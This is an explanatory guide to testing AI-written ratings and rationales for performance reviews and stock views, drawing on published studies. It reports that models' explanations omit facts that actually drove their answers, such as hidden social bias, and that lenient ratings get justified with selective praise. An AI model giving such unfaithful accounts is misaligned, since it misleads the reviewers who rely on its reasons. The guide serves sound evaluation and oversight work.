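Testing one fact at a time can miss a pattern in what a model leaves out. Matton and colleagues developed a method covering all the facts in a question. A second model lists the facts and writes versions of the question, each with one fact removed or changed. The model under test answers each version 50 times. Its explanations should often mention the facts that change its answers and seldom mention the others.

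They measure a fact's effect by comparing the answers before and after each edit:

effect = Σ P′(a) × ln[P′(a) ÷ P(a)]

Here P(a) is the share of answers choosing option a before the edit, P′(a) is the share afterwards, and Σ means adding up over all the options. If a fact has several edited versions, its effect is the average. The result is 0 when an edit changes nothing. In the nursing example, the first candidate's share rose from 26% to 70% and the second's fell from 74% to 30%, so the effect is

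0.70 × ln(0.70 ÷ 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.74) = 0.42

None of the explanations mentioned gender. A model's faithfulness score is the correlation between how large an effect each fact has and how often the model's explanations present that fact as an influence, with 1 being the best possible score.

On 30 questions designed to elicit social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, with wide margins of error. On 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. These models are now old, so the patterns are more interesting than the scores. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, but none of its explanations mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

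A model with a higher score can also have a worse fault. GPT-3.5 scored best on the social bias questions, but its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o more often declined to choose between two people and attributed this to the question's ambiguity, when the mention of their social identity also influenced it. A hiring manager would probably care more about GPT-3.5's hidden bias, so it helps to check which influences the explanations omit before comparing scores.

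Pawar and colleagues made a similar comparison with eight newer models and settings, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. For each of 100 invented clients, the model chose one of 13 financial advisers and ranked the three client characteristics it named as the most influential. These rankings correlated only weakly with the characteristics' measured effects on the choice (0.35 on average). In 58% of responses, changing at least one unnamed characteristic altered the choice more often than changing the weakest of the three named ones.

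That 58% probably overstates the problem. The comparison is between the strongest of 15 unnamed characteristics and the weakest of three named ones, and each score comes from only three repeats, so chance alone would produce some apparent omissions. When models judged prompts with only three or four risky features, leaving few unnamed ones to compare, the figure was 26%. Still, a list of three main reasons doesn't reliably show what can be left unchecked, so anyone testing a review of Dana should also change a few important facts that the review doesn't cite.

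### True reasons that would not change the outcome

People often read reasons as advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family whose application for public housing is rejected both because they have too many assets and because they own a suitable home. A model's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family reduces their assets and applies again, they will still be rejected because they own the home.

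Arunkumar tested 20 models on refusals from seven sets of rules, covering access to software, food assistance, student aid and public housing. An explanation was valid if changing only the facts it cited, and not the request itself, could reverse the refusal. The rules were exact, so a program could check this. Under six of the seven sets of rules, when a refusal had several independent reasons, an explanation that gave just one was almost never valid.

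For refusals with several reasons, the share of valid explanations ranged from 23% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest. Asking the models for every rule that caused the refusal raised this share by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that started below 90%. Strong models also struggled with refusals that had four or more independent reasons.

Three model judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations as correct, giving them 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones, scoring 0.56 to 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Most of the reasons were true, so the judges may have been right to call them correct. When Arunkumar instead asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the best judge scored 0.97, but the weakest scored only 0.67.

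An explanation can pass Arunkumar's test without giving good advice, because it passes if *some* change to the facts it names would reverse the decision, even if it doesn't specify which change. Making the exact changes that three small models suggested to applicants reversed only 17% to 21% of refusals.

The study tests whether models can explain somebody else's rules, not their own judgements. No set of rules settles Dana's rating, so her manager can't calculate the answer in the same way, but she can still run a version of the test. Suppose the review says that the late handover guide kept Dana from a higher rating. In a copy of the file, the manager changes the guide's delivery date from 20 June to 30 May, removes the complaint about the delay, and asks for the rating again. If the rating stays the same, she should look for other reasons before telling Dana that punctuality will be enough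 to raise her rating.

### Objections to editing the file

When two reasons are each enough to produce a rating, a deletion test that removes one at a time can miss both, because the other is still in place. The solution is to remove them together. Suppose replacing both the covenant and the customer concentration lowers Ostrey's default risk to 3.9%. That is 1.3 points below the 5.2% from replacing the covenant alone, so customer concentration does affect the rating once the covenant has been replaced.

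Six cited facts make 15 pairs, which is a lot to test, so the checker can start by replacing all six at once. If the rating doesn't change, the model could reach it without the stated reasons.

Pawar and colleagues used the opposite approach, keeping one fact and hiding the others. If the model still gives its original answer, that fact was enough by itself, even if another fact would also have been enough. For an estimate of default risk, the checker also needs the model's estimate from an almost empty file. If that is also 9%, getting 9% with only the covenant doesn't show whether the covenant affected the estimate.

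Facts that usually go together cause a related problem. If the analyst removes Ostrey's profit figure, the model may infer it from the dividend. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail in such cases and suggest editing several facts at once.

Another objection is that edited files are unnatural. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that strange text can make a model refuse to answer, and that model-written text may contain patterns that influence the result, so realistic values are safer than blanks. Liu and Liu rejected any invented disclosure that would have required changes elsewhere in the filing to be consistent. In their experiment with real disclosures, they also made the same kind of edit to an unrelated passage, which moved the 27B model's probability of "sell" by only 0.1 points.

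Mayne and colleagues compared real cases from existing datasets instead of editing text. A manager could compare Dana with a colleague whose record differs mainly in when the handover guide arrived. But two employees rarely differ in only one respect, so it would be harder to tell what caused a difference in their ratings. Editing is better for isolating a single fact, and real cases are useful for checking that the result also holds for unedited files.

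Herrewijnen and colleagues' earlier point that small changes in wording can alter a model's answer applies here too. Using several neutral replacements reduces the influence of any one wording, and the noise floor shows how much variation remains. Repeated runs account for answers that vary even when the wording stays the same.

Finally, a model may already know the fact that the checker removed, so the checker can test for this by asking the model about the fact after the edit. When Liu and Liu did this with their twenty real filings, the models could still answer correctly for three companies, either from training or from traces left in the file. For those companies, a small effect from removing the disclosure would be weak evidence that the model had ignored it.

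## Testing whether the rating itself can be relied on

Even if Dana's manager has removed every unsupported claim from the review, and deletion tests show that the remaining facts affected the rating, the rating may still be too generous, change on the next run, or have little to do with how well Dana does her job. To find out, the checker needs more than one rating. The easiest way to get more is to rate the same file again, then to reword the question. The checker can then bring in a second rater, look at the ratings of everyone else on the scale, and compare the rating with later outcomes.

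### Rating the same file again

The checker runs Dana's file through the same model and prompt 20 times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. Suppose she gets twelve 3s and eight 4s. The chance that two employees with records identical to hers would get different ratings is then

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48

or nearly half. Taking the most common rating from five runs helps surprisingly little. The majority would be a 3 about 68% of the time, so two identical employees would still get different ratings 43% of the time. Dana's record is on the border between a 3 and a 4, and someone has to go back to the criteria and decide.

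Some systems have a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Using it would make repeat ratings more consistent, but it would also hide how close the case was, and a trivial rewording might still reverse the rating.

The next step is to reword the prompt, for example by writing "assess" for "evaluate" or by listing the criteria in a different order. The form's owner should agree that the versions mean the same thing before seeing any results. If Dana's rating varies as much between wordings as ratings vary between employees, the ratings mostly reflect how the form is worded.

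Investment scores can be unstable too. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) asked four AI services to score Spanish shares from 0 to 1. The errors they list include a score of 0.75 that changed when they repeated an equivalent prompt, and a default score of 0.85 for every bank. They don't report how often such errors occurred.

### Agreement with a second rater

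A second rater should work from the same record without seeing the model's rating or its reasons. One common measure of their agreement is weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement ÷ average squared disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Because of the squaring, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Here are invented ratings for ten employees:

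| Employee | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Second manager | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The raters differ by one point on five employees, so the average squared disagreement is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. To find the chance level, the checker compares each of the model's ten ratings with each of the manager's ten. The squared differences over those 100 pairs add up to 86, an average of 0.86, so

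weighted kappa = 1 − (0.5 ÷ 0.86) = 0.42

The two raters never differ by more than a point, but this is weak evidence of agreement because they give almost everyone a 3 or a 4. If the model had given all ten employees a 4, it would still have matched the manager on five of them, and kappa would have been 0.

Ten employees are too few for a real test. If the model had given J a 2, kappa would have jumped to 0.63.

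Even strong agreement would not show that the ratings are right. The model may have picked up the manager's opinion from the prompt, or both raters may be too generous.

### How far people agree with each other

It is unreasonable to expect a model to agree with a manager more closely than another manager would. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and estimated the reliability of one supervisor's ratings, judged against another's, at 0.65, where 1 is perfect. It was lower for managerial jobs (0.57) than for others (0.68). An older, widely used estimate was 0.52. These figures come from correlations, which ignore differences in overall generosity. If one supervisor rated everyone exactly one point higher than another did, their ratings would correlate perfectly, but their weighted kappa would be below 1.

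Much of a rating reflects the person who gives it. *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two groups of more than 2,000 managers. Each manager was rated by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. The raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one group and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%. These ratings were made for staff development, so the shares may differ for ratings that affect pay.

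Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues later disputed Scullen's method, pointing out in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* that this type of statistical model can give misleading results. They also describe a 2010 analysis, *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, which attributed 57.6% of the variation to individual raters and another 22% to whether the rater was a boss, peer or subordinate. For supervisors alone, *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, also by Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, puts the rater's share above 49% and that of general performance above 27%. The exact split is uncertain, but in all of these estimates the rater accounts for more of the variation than the performance does.

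Some of that variation may be informative. One supervisor might see an employee mainly with clients while another sees her organising deliveries, and she may be better at one than the other. When two raters disagree about Dana, the checker should ask what each of them saw before averaging their scores.

Using one model to rate everybody would remove some differences between managers, but any quirk in the model would affect the whole company. Managers' differences can also still affect the ratings through the record the model reads, since a harsh manager writes harsher notes.

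### Ratings bunched in the middle and at the top

Managers give far more high ratings than low ones and seldom use the bottom of the scale. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini does the same. The model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). About 60% received a 3, and hardly any received a lower rating.

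Rilke and Sliwka then defined the ratings by rank. A 5 was for the best 20% of these chief executives, a 4 for the next 20%, and so on down to a 1 for the worst 20%. The model gave only 0.2% of them a 1, about one person instead of a hundred, and gave 3.4% a 2. The average rating rose from 3.41 to 3.57. When the model rated five chief executives at a time, the ratings spread out more, but only 0.8% received a 1 and the average rose again.

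Many of the ratings must be wrong, even though nobody can say objectively which chief executives did badly. By definition, 40% belonged in the bottom two groups, but the model put only 3.6% there, so it must have rated at least 36% of all the chief executives too highly.

The prompts contained only the names of the executive and the company, so the model had to rely on information from its training data. A rater with so little to go on might reasonably avoid harsh ratings. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model also learned to be lenient from public writing about business leaders, most of which is favourable. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

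The second experiment used job applications. GPT-5-mini wrote applications for three entry-level jobs at five levels of quality, and a separate copy of the model, which was not given the intended levels, rated them. With ordinary labels and one application at a time, the rater gave most of the worst applications a 2 or a 3. When it used the 20% groups and rated five applications together, it put close to 20% in each group, as instructed.

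But ratings can have the correct spread and still be wrong. Defining the ratings by rank barely changed how far they were from the intended quality. Rating five applications at a time did help, cutting the average error from 0.75 points to 0.51 with ordinary labels. Real applications would probably be harder to rate, because the same model wrote the test applications to match its own idea of good and bad.

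The batches of five were also random, so most contained both strong and weak applications. If everyone on Dana's team of five is good, a model that compares them might create an artificial contrast by marking someone down.

The third experiment had an objective answer. Online workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, and the rater saw each worker's results for only ten of them, together with the average and spread for all workers. When asked to estimate the worker's overall percentage, the model's ratings closely followed

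rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the ten images

A worker who got three out of ten right therefore received about 36, not 30. This is sensible because the overall average was 42.5% and a low score on one set of ten is partly bad luck.

In an earlier experiment, people doing the same task also used the evidence sensibly on average, but individuals varied widely. They rated workers about 10 points higher when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus. The model gave the same ratings either way. Its ratings were closer to the workers' true scores than people's were, by about 9 points without a bonus and 13 with one.

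The model was lenient when it had little information, and the leniency disappeared when it had a relevant measurement and knew how other people had scored. Dana's file can't provide a score out of 100, but an HR department can count how often its system gives each rating. If there are almost no 1s or 2s, the department can have people rate the weakest records blind.

### What bunching does to the written reasons

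Rilke and Sliwka's model returned only numbers, so the effect on written rationales is an inference. But if a model gives a 4 to someone whose work merits a 2, its rationale must justify the 4. Most files contain something to praise, so the model can do so with only true claims. It can also describe a missed deadline as "an opportunity to strengthen planning".

The reasons also become less informative. If 60% of a department gets "meets expectations", the same phrases have to describe both someone who nearly got a 4 and someone who nearly got a 2. The checker can put five such reviews side by side with the names removed. If the employees' own manager can't tell whose review is whose, the reviews contain little specific information about any one employee.

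The label can mislead readers as well. Dana will probably take "exceeds expectations" to mean she stood out, unless she knows half her department received the same rating. Printing that share beside the rating is an easy way to correct this.

### Models that prefer certain shares

A model's investment ratings can be well spread and still reflect preferences that have nothing to do with the file. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models equally many arguments for buying and for selling each of 427 large US stocks. Another model had written the arguments, and each one forecast a 5% rise or a 5% fall. The models had to choose "buy" or "sell", ten times per stock, with the arguments in a new order each time. Lee and colleagues scored the results as

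(buys − sells) ÷ (buys + sells)

which is 0 for an even split, 1 if the model always buys and −1 if it always sells.

On the same balanced evidence about industrial companies, the sector a pump maker like Norvale would belong to, DeepSeek-V3 chose "buy" 89% of the time (a score of 0.78) and GPT-4.1 did so 45% of the time (a score of −0.10). Five of the six models favoured technology over every other sector. All six favoured the largest companies over the smallest. All six also favoured betting that recent price movements would reverse rather than continue, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only slightly.

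These preferences also made the models less likely to change their decisions. When all the arguments went against a model's preference, it nearly always changed its decision. It changed far less often when the arguments were mixed, even if most of them opposed its preference. In the test on price movements, most models changed their decision less than 60% of the time when the forecast move was 15% in the opposing arguments and only 5% in the supporting ones.

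Some of this could be reasonable, since a model may draw on information about a famous company that the arguments left out. The models also had no "hold" option, which a cautious analyst would have chosen. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design works less well for reasoning models, which can detect how the evidence has been arranged. But an analyst who wants a view based on Norvale's accounts needs to know how much of that view comes from other sources.

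She can find out with a smaller version of the test. She writes a file on Norvale with equally strong points for and against, shuffles them, and asks the model for a view 20 times. Then she describes a large software company in the same terms and repeats the test. If Norvale gets six "buy" views and the software company gets 17, she should be wary of using the model to choose between sectors.

### Following what happens afterwards

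The strongest test of share ratings is to record them and wait to see how the shares perform. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk work for Spain's securities regulator, which published their paper, although the views are their own. They had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index, each month from April 2025 to January 2026. For each service, they simulated buying the five shares with the highest scores and betting against the five with the lowest. The table shows averages across the four services.

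| Prompt | Monthly return above the index | Shares correctly predicted to beat or trail the index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Set factors and weights | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Set factors and weights, with a person correcting errors | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The return from the simple question was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other two returns look excellent, but ten months is a very short record. With set factors and weights, ChatGPT was right about 12 of the 35 shares in its worst month and 25 in its best. Human correction raised the average return without improving the proportion of correct predictions. The returns appear to be calculated before trading costs.

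An accuracy of 55.4% is weak evidence of skill. Each service made 350 predictions with each prompt. If these were independent, guessing would usually score between 45% and 55%. Shares in one index tend to move together, so the true range is wider.

Another problem is the timing of the human corrections. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk collected the first two sets of scores on the first trading day of each month, but the corrections could take longer. Although the researchers restricted the evidence to what was available before the month began, a person correcting a score several days later might already have seen which way the price was going.

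### Testing on a past the model remembers

An analyst can back-test a model by giving it old company accounts and comparing its ratings with how the shares later performed. This can produce hundreds of results in an afternoon, but they can be badly misleading if the model's training data includes the outcomes.

Suppose a model was trained on text written up to 2025, and the analyst asks it to rate Norvale using only the accounts for 2022. If a rival made a generous bid for Norvale in 2024, the training text may mention it. The model recommends "buy" and gives widening margins as the reason, which looks like foresight. But the recommendation may have come from the bid rather than the margins, and the method may fail on next year's accounts.

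Telling the model to ignore later events is not enough. Lee and colleagues cite research in which models did not reliably set aside what they had learned, even when told to. Hiding the company's name may not work either, because an unusual product or a revenue figure can identify the company.

To keep known outcomes from influencing the ratings, the analyst should count only outcomes from after the model's training ended and switch off web search. If the model does much better on earlier years than on later ones, its ratings probably drew on outcomes in its training data, although a change in the market could have the same effect. She should also set aside some of the later results to test the prompt she chooses, because if she tries 20 prompts on the same past data and picks the best, part of its success will be luck.

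Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk avoided the model's side of this problem by collecting scores before the returns existed. Any firm can do the same by saving each view with its date and the model's version, though it must wait for the results.

A performance review file may reveal the outcome. If HR tests a system on reviews from 2023 and the files list employees' current job titles, those titles show which employees have since been promoted.

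### Testing again when the model changes

A test result applies only to the model that produced it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the 14-model audit cited earlier for its gender results, also tested race. It gave each model 24,024 pairs of résumés for real job advertisements and recorded whether the model recommended inviting each candidate to a phone interview. The résumés in each pair differed only in the candidate's name, one common among Black Americans and the other among White Americans.

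GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, invited only the candidate with the White name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. The gap is

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

in favour of White names. Every model released in 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no significant gap. An employer that had adjusted its scores to offset the first model's bias would have made the second model's bias worse.

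The audit included only one model from 2023, so it can't establish how that generation as a whole behaved. The models also answered with a single word, and a system that writes reasons first may behave differently. But the results are a strong reason to repeat the test whenever the model changes, particularly since such a bias may not show up in the stated reasons.

The test has to be large enough to distinguish bias from chance. With 200 pairs, a model like GPT-3.5-turbo would treat the two candidates differently in about 12, perhaps favouring the White name in eight and the Black name in four. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. About 1,000 pairs would usually be enough to detect a gap of this size, and software can create them by swapping the names.

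### Ratings with no outcome to check

It may take years to find out whether the analyst was right about Norvale's shares, and it may never be possible to settle whether Dana deserved a 3. The checker can still choose in advance some earlier signs to look for, such as Norvale's next two quarterly margins and number of cancelled orders, or the faults that turn up in the six months after the migration Dana worked on. These signs test only parts of the reasoning, so a good result only partly supports the rating.

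The checker can also make files whose correct order is obvious. She copies Dana's record, adds two missed deadlines to the copy, removes two of the test logs, and asks the system to rate it. This test is easy, so a system that doesn't give the altered copy a lower rating can't be trusted with finer distinctions.

Some outcomes that seem to confirm a rating are partly caused by it. If Dana gets a 4 and then a promotion, the promotion doesn't confirm the 4, because the 4 helped her get it. Next year's rating is also poor evidence if the manager has read this year's. A lender sees repayments only from companies it lent to, so it can't easily learn how many of its rejections were mistakes.

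Where no outcome is available, the wording should tell the reader how far the rating has been checked. For Dana, it might say:

> She received a 3 out of 5 (meets expectations), as did 58% of her grade. Her record is close to a 4, since 12 of 20 model runs produced a 3 and the other 8 produced a 4. A second manager, working from the same documents, also gave her a 3. We have no later results to check this judgement against.

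And for Norvale:

> As of 7 October, we rate the shares a "buy", with low confidence. Of 20 model runs on the same file, 13 gave "buy" and seven gave "hold". We have no record yet of how well this method picks shares. We will review the recommendation after the February results, or sooner if the operating margin falls.

The 13 runs out of 20 show only how consistently the model answers, not that Norvale has a 65% chance of beating the market. A model that always said "buy" would score 100%. To state a probability, the analyst should make a separate forecast, such as a 60% chance that the shares beat their sector over the next 12 months. After a few hundred forecasts at 60%, she can check whether about 60% of them came true.

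## How the human reviewer should read the rationale

A human reviewer still has to read the rationale and decide whether to accept the rating. The rationale can change her mind even if it tells her nothing new, so the order she reads things in matters.

### How reasons change readers' minds

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) with everyday questions, on which most people would trust their own judgement. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, and used the correct answer and one wrong answer from each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of the 200 answers. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" is that a bedroom is private, and the argument against is that people in many households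 share one, but neither gives any new information about the person.

Palta and colleagues collected ratings of each answer on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five ratings were made with the argument for the answer, five with the argument against it and five with both. The ratings without an argument came from an earlier study.

| What people read | Social, correct answer | Social, wrong answer | General, correct answer | General, wrong answer |
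|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

The same answer scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with an argument for it than with an argument against it. This result is the most secure because it doesn't depend on the earlier study.

The arguments also seem to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without arguments, the correct answers scored 1.8 to 1.9 points above the wrong ones, but with arguments the gap was 0.9 to 1.5 points. The gap shrank partly because arguments *for* the correct answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers start to doubt something obvious when a model argues for it. The new raters may also have used the scale differently from the earlier ones.

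Asking another model to read the rationale does not avoid the problem. Palta and colleagues gave the same task to 17 models, and the arguments against correct answers lowered the OpenAI models' ratings by 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 for people.

A longer rationale can make a reader more confident without making her better at spotting errors. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), 301 people read models' explanations of their answers to quiz and exam questions, then estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers scored them by how often they gave a correct answer a higher estimate than a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. With ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which readers don't normally see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

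In a second experiment, the explanations came in three lengths. The longest were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest were about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." People were most confident after reading the longest explanations, but scored 0.54 with those and 0.57 with the shortest. Palta and colleagues found almost no relation between an argument's length and its effect, but they did not deliberately vary length.

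Readers responded sensibly to wording such as "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues counted only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged the answers more accurately. A confident tone is therefore useful only if it matches the model's real chance of being right, and in most performance reviews nothing ensures that it does.

Readers also like qualities that a fluent writer can supply without good evidence. In one of the two datasets that Li and colleagues scored by hand, completeness and plausibility predicted people's preferences better than correctness did.

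A recommendation can influence people even when nobody varies the reasons for it. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 people four minutes at a time to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. People chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant followed them in some circumstances.

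The researchers matched the candidates for quality, so following the AI didn't mean choosing someone worse. People might resist the AI's recommendation more when one candidate is clearly better. But a recommendation is likely to matter in a close call like Dana's rating, which is on the border between a 3 and a 4.

### Errors that an explanation makes easy to check

An explanation helps most when checking it takes less work than redoing the evaluation. If a review links to the test logs, the reader can confirm "Dana signed all four test logs" in a minute, but checking "Her contribution was outstanding" takes as long as rating Dana from scratch.

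An experiment published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority shows the difference. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for credit, then accept or challenge five decisions by an algorithm, three of which were wrong. Everyone received an explanation. The basic one listed all the data available to the algorithm. Others showed which facts it had used and how much each had counted, and the fullest also gave the exact rule. The table shows how many people challenged each wrong decision.

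| Error | List of data | Facts used and their importance | Fullest explanation, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 94% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 31% |

People only had to compare two lines to catch the wrong data. The explanation listed a debt collection account opened against the applicant, and the applicant's profile listed none. But to catch the ignored facts, people had to question the algorithm's logic, which had rejected someone earning £280,000 without considering income. More detail about that logic made them less likely to question it. Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is good, though the experiment did not test this directly.

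People given the fullest explanation were also slightly more confident than those given the list of data that they could challenge a wrong decision (76% against 72%), but they judged fewer of the five decisions correctly (75% against 82%). A reviewer's feeling that a rationale helped her is therefore poor evidence that it did.

The experiment is a limited guide to professional review. Its participants were members of the public in the applicant's position, and the three errors were probably not equally hard to spot, whichever explanation people saw. The benefit for the checkable error was only about two points, partly because nearly everyone caught it anyway. Every group received an explanation, so the results can't show how much the basic list helped.

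### A procedure for the reviewer

The experiments suggest the following order of work:

1. Rate the case from the record before seeing the AI's rating.
2. Read the evidence notes before the prose.
3. Read an equally polished case for a different rating.
4. Mark the claims that the record does not support.
5. Write down the final rating and what changed it.

A manager should rate Dana from the record and save that rating, along with the passage that most influenced it, before seeing the AI's 4. Once she has seen the 4, she can no longer find out what she would have given Dana without it. If she has already asked the AI for a draft, or wrote the prompt herself, a second manager should do this step.

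None of these experiments shows that saving a first rating protects the final one. Palta and colleagues report a "strong anchoring effect" of initial ratings, but those ratings came from the earlier study, not from the same readers before they saw the arguments. Saving the first rating at least makes any influence visible, because anyone can compare it with the final one.

The reviewer should read the frozen notes before the prose. The notes are shorter and less persuasive, and they contain quotations she can check. If she reads the prose first, she may search the notes for whatever confirms it. The notes may also be selective, so she should compare them with the passages she relied on for her own rating.

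The reviewer should compare the rationale with one written just as carefully for a different rating. A single rationale shows only that someone could argue for the rating, but comparing two shows which facts they disagree about. The reviewer should then check those facts in the record. She should not simply choose a rating between the two, because in a study by Palta and colleagues, people who read both sides gave right and wrong answers more similar ratings than people who read neither.

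After reading both cases, the reviewer should **mark unsupported claims** in each, using the claim-by-claim check described earlier. By then she knows which claims the rating depends on and can start with those. If she checks only one case, the other will look stronger than it is.

**Record what changed.** Suppose the analyst's first view of Norvale was "hold" and the AI's was "buy". Her record might read (the details are invented):

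> My first view was hold, because customers might cancel orders. I changed it to buy after reading a note in the accounts that I had missed, which says that customers cannot cancel after paying a deposit.

That is a good reason to change her mind, and a colleague can check it. A manager who moves Dana from a 3 to a 4 because "the review brings out how much she contributed" has not named any evidence. She should find some or go back to her first rating. A reviewer can also change her mind without new evidence, for example because she had misread a criterion. In that case she should name the criterion.

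A reviewer who follows all five steps can still make the rating worse. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most of them knew little about the subjects and had only the explanation to judge by. Human review is useful only if the reviewer has the record, relevant expertise or, preferably, both.

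### The opposite-case test

An organisation can also use opposed rationales to test whether its reviews are informative. Here are two invented examples for Dana, written from the corrected record.

> *Exceeds expectations.* Dana wrote the test plan for the billing migration, ran all four rounds of testing and trained 12 people in finance. The migration went live two weeks early. She also found time to cover for the release manager in August. A late handover guide was a small lapse in a year of broad and dependable work.

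> *Meets expectations.* Dana did the testing her role required and trained 12 people in finance. The migration went live two weeks early under Omar Haddad's leadership. However, finance received her handover guide three weeks late and found three errors after the launch. She had a solid year and should now work on seeing projects through.

Both are factually accurate, but they differ in which facts they include and in phrases such as "a small lapse" and "that her role required". The higher rating requires Dana to have prevented a delay by solving a problem. Neither mentions her doing so, so the reviewer still has to check the test logs.

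For the test, the organisation takes past cases where people working from the record have already agreed on a rating. For each case, a model writes one rationale for the agreed rating and one for a different rating, under the same instructions and at the same length. Readers who have seen neither the record nor the agreed rating get both rationales in random order and say which they think fits the record.

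If readers do no better than guessing, the prose gives them no usable evidence about which rating is right. They might find both rationales convincing, including the one for the wrong rating. The ratings may still be good, since the people who set them had the record.

The test needs a fair number of cases. With 20, someone who guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so a score of 15 is decent evidence that the prose helps. A score of 11 shows very little, because readers' long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. If readers get 52 of 100 cases right, the range narrows to about 42% to 62%, and the organisation can rule out a large benefit.

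If 80% of the agreed ratings are "meets expectations", a reader who always picks the "meets" rationale will score 80% without learning anything from the text. The agreed rating should therefore be the higher of the two in half the cases. The organisation should also check that the model argues equally well for both ratings, since a weak case for the wrong one would make the test too easy.

Next, the readers get the records and try again. If they can now tell which rationale fits, the records contain evidence missing from the reviews, which should quote more of it. If they still can't tell, the records are too thin or the criteria too vague to separate the ratings, and rewriting the reviews won't help.

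A manager who has only Dana's review can't run a statistical test, but she can ask a colleague to read the two cases without knowing the rating. If the colleague finds both equally convincing, the manager should base her decision on the record and ignore the prose.

### Who has to give reasons

The form on which a reviewer enters her decision can also make her more likely to agree with the AI's rating. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. In evidence to the ICO, the UK's information regulator, the Home Office said that the tool's rules recommend a next action for officials to consider, and that the wider programme aims to free staff time for work such as handling cases.

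According to the campaign group Privacy International, which studied documents disclosed about the tool, officials must explain their decision if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. In a statement the group published, lawyers who represent migrants said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. In August 2025 the group complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, Computer Weekly reported. The group's summary of the complaint, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, argues that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review.

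These claims come from the Home Office's opponents, and an unequal form does not prove that officials approve bad recommendations. Someone would have to re-examine a sample of the accepted recommendations to establish that. IPIC also applies rules to case records, and the complaint is not about AI-written prose. But an HR system could easily use the same kind of form, suggesting a 4 for Dana and opening a text box only if her manager changes the rating.

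Suppose a caseworker can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write for ten minutes to reject one. If she has doubts about six of her 30 cases, acting on those doubts takes an extra hour. She will probably write explanations only for the rejections she is sure about and accept the other recommendations.

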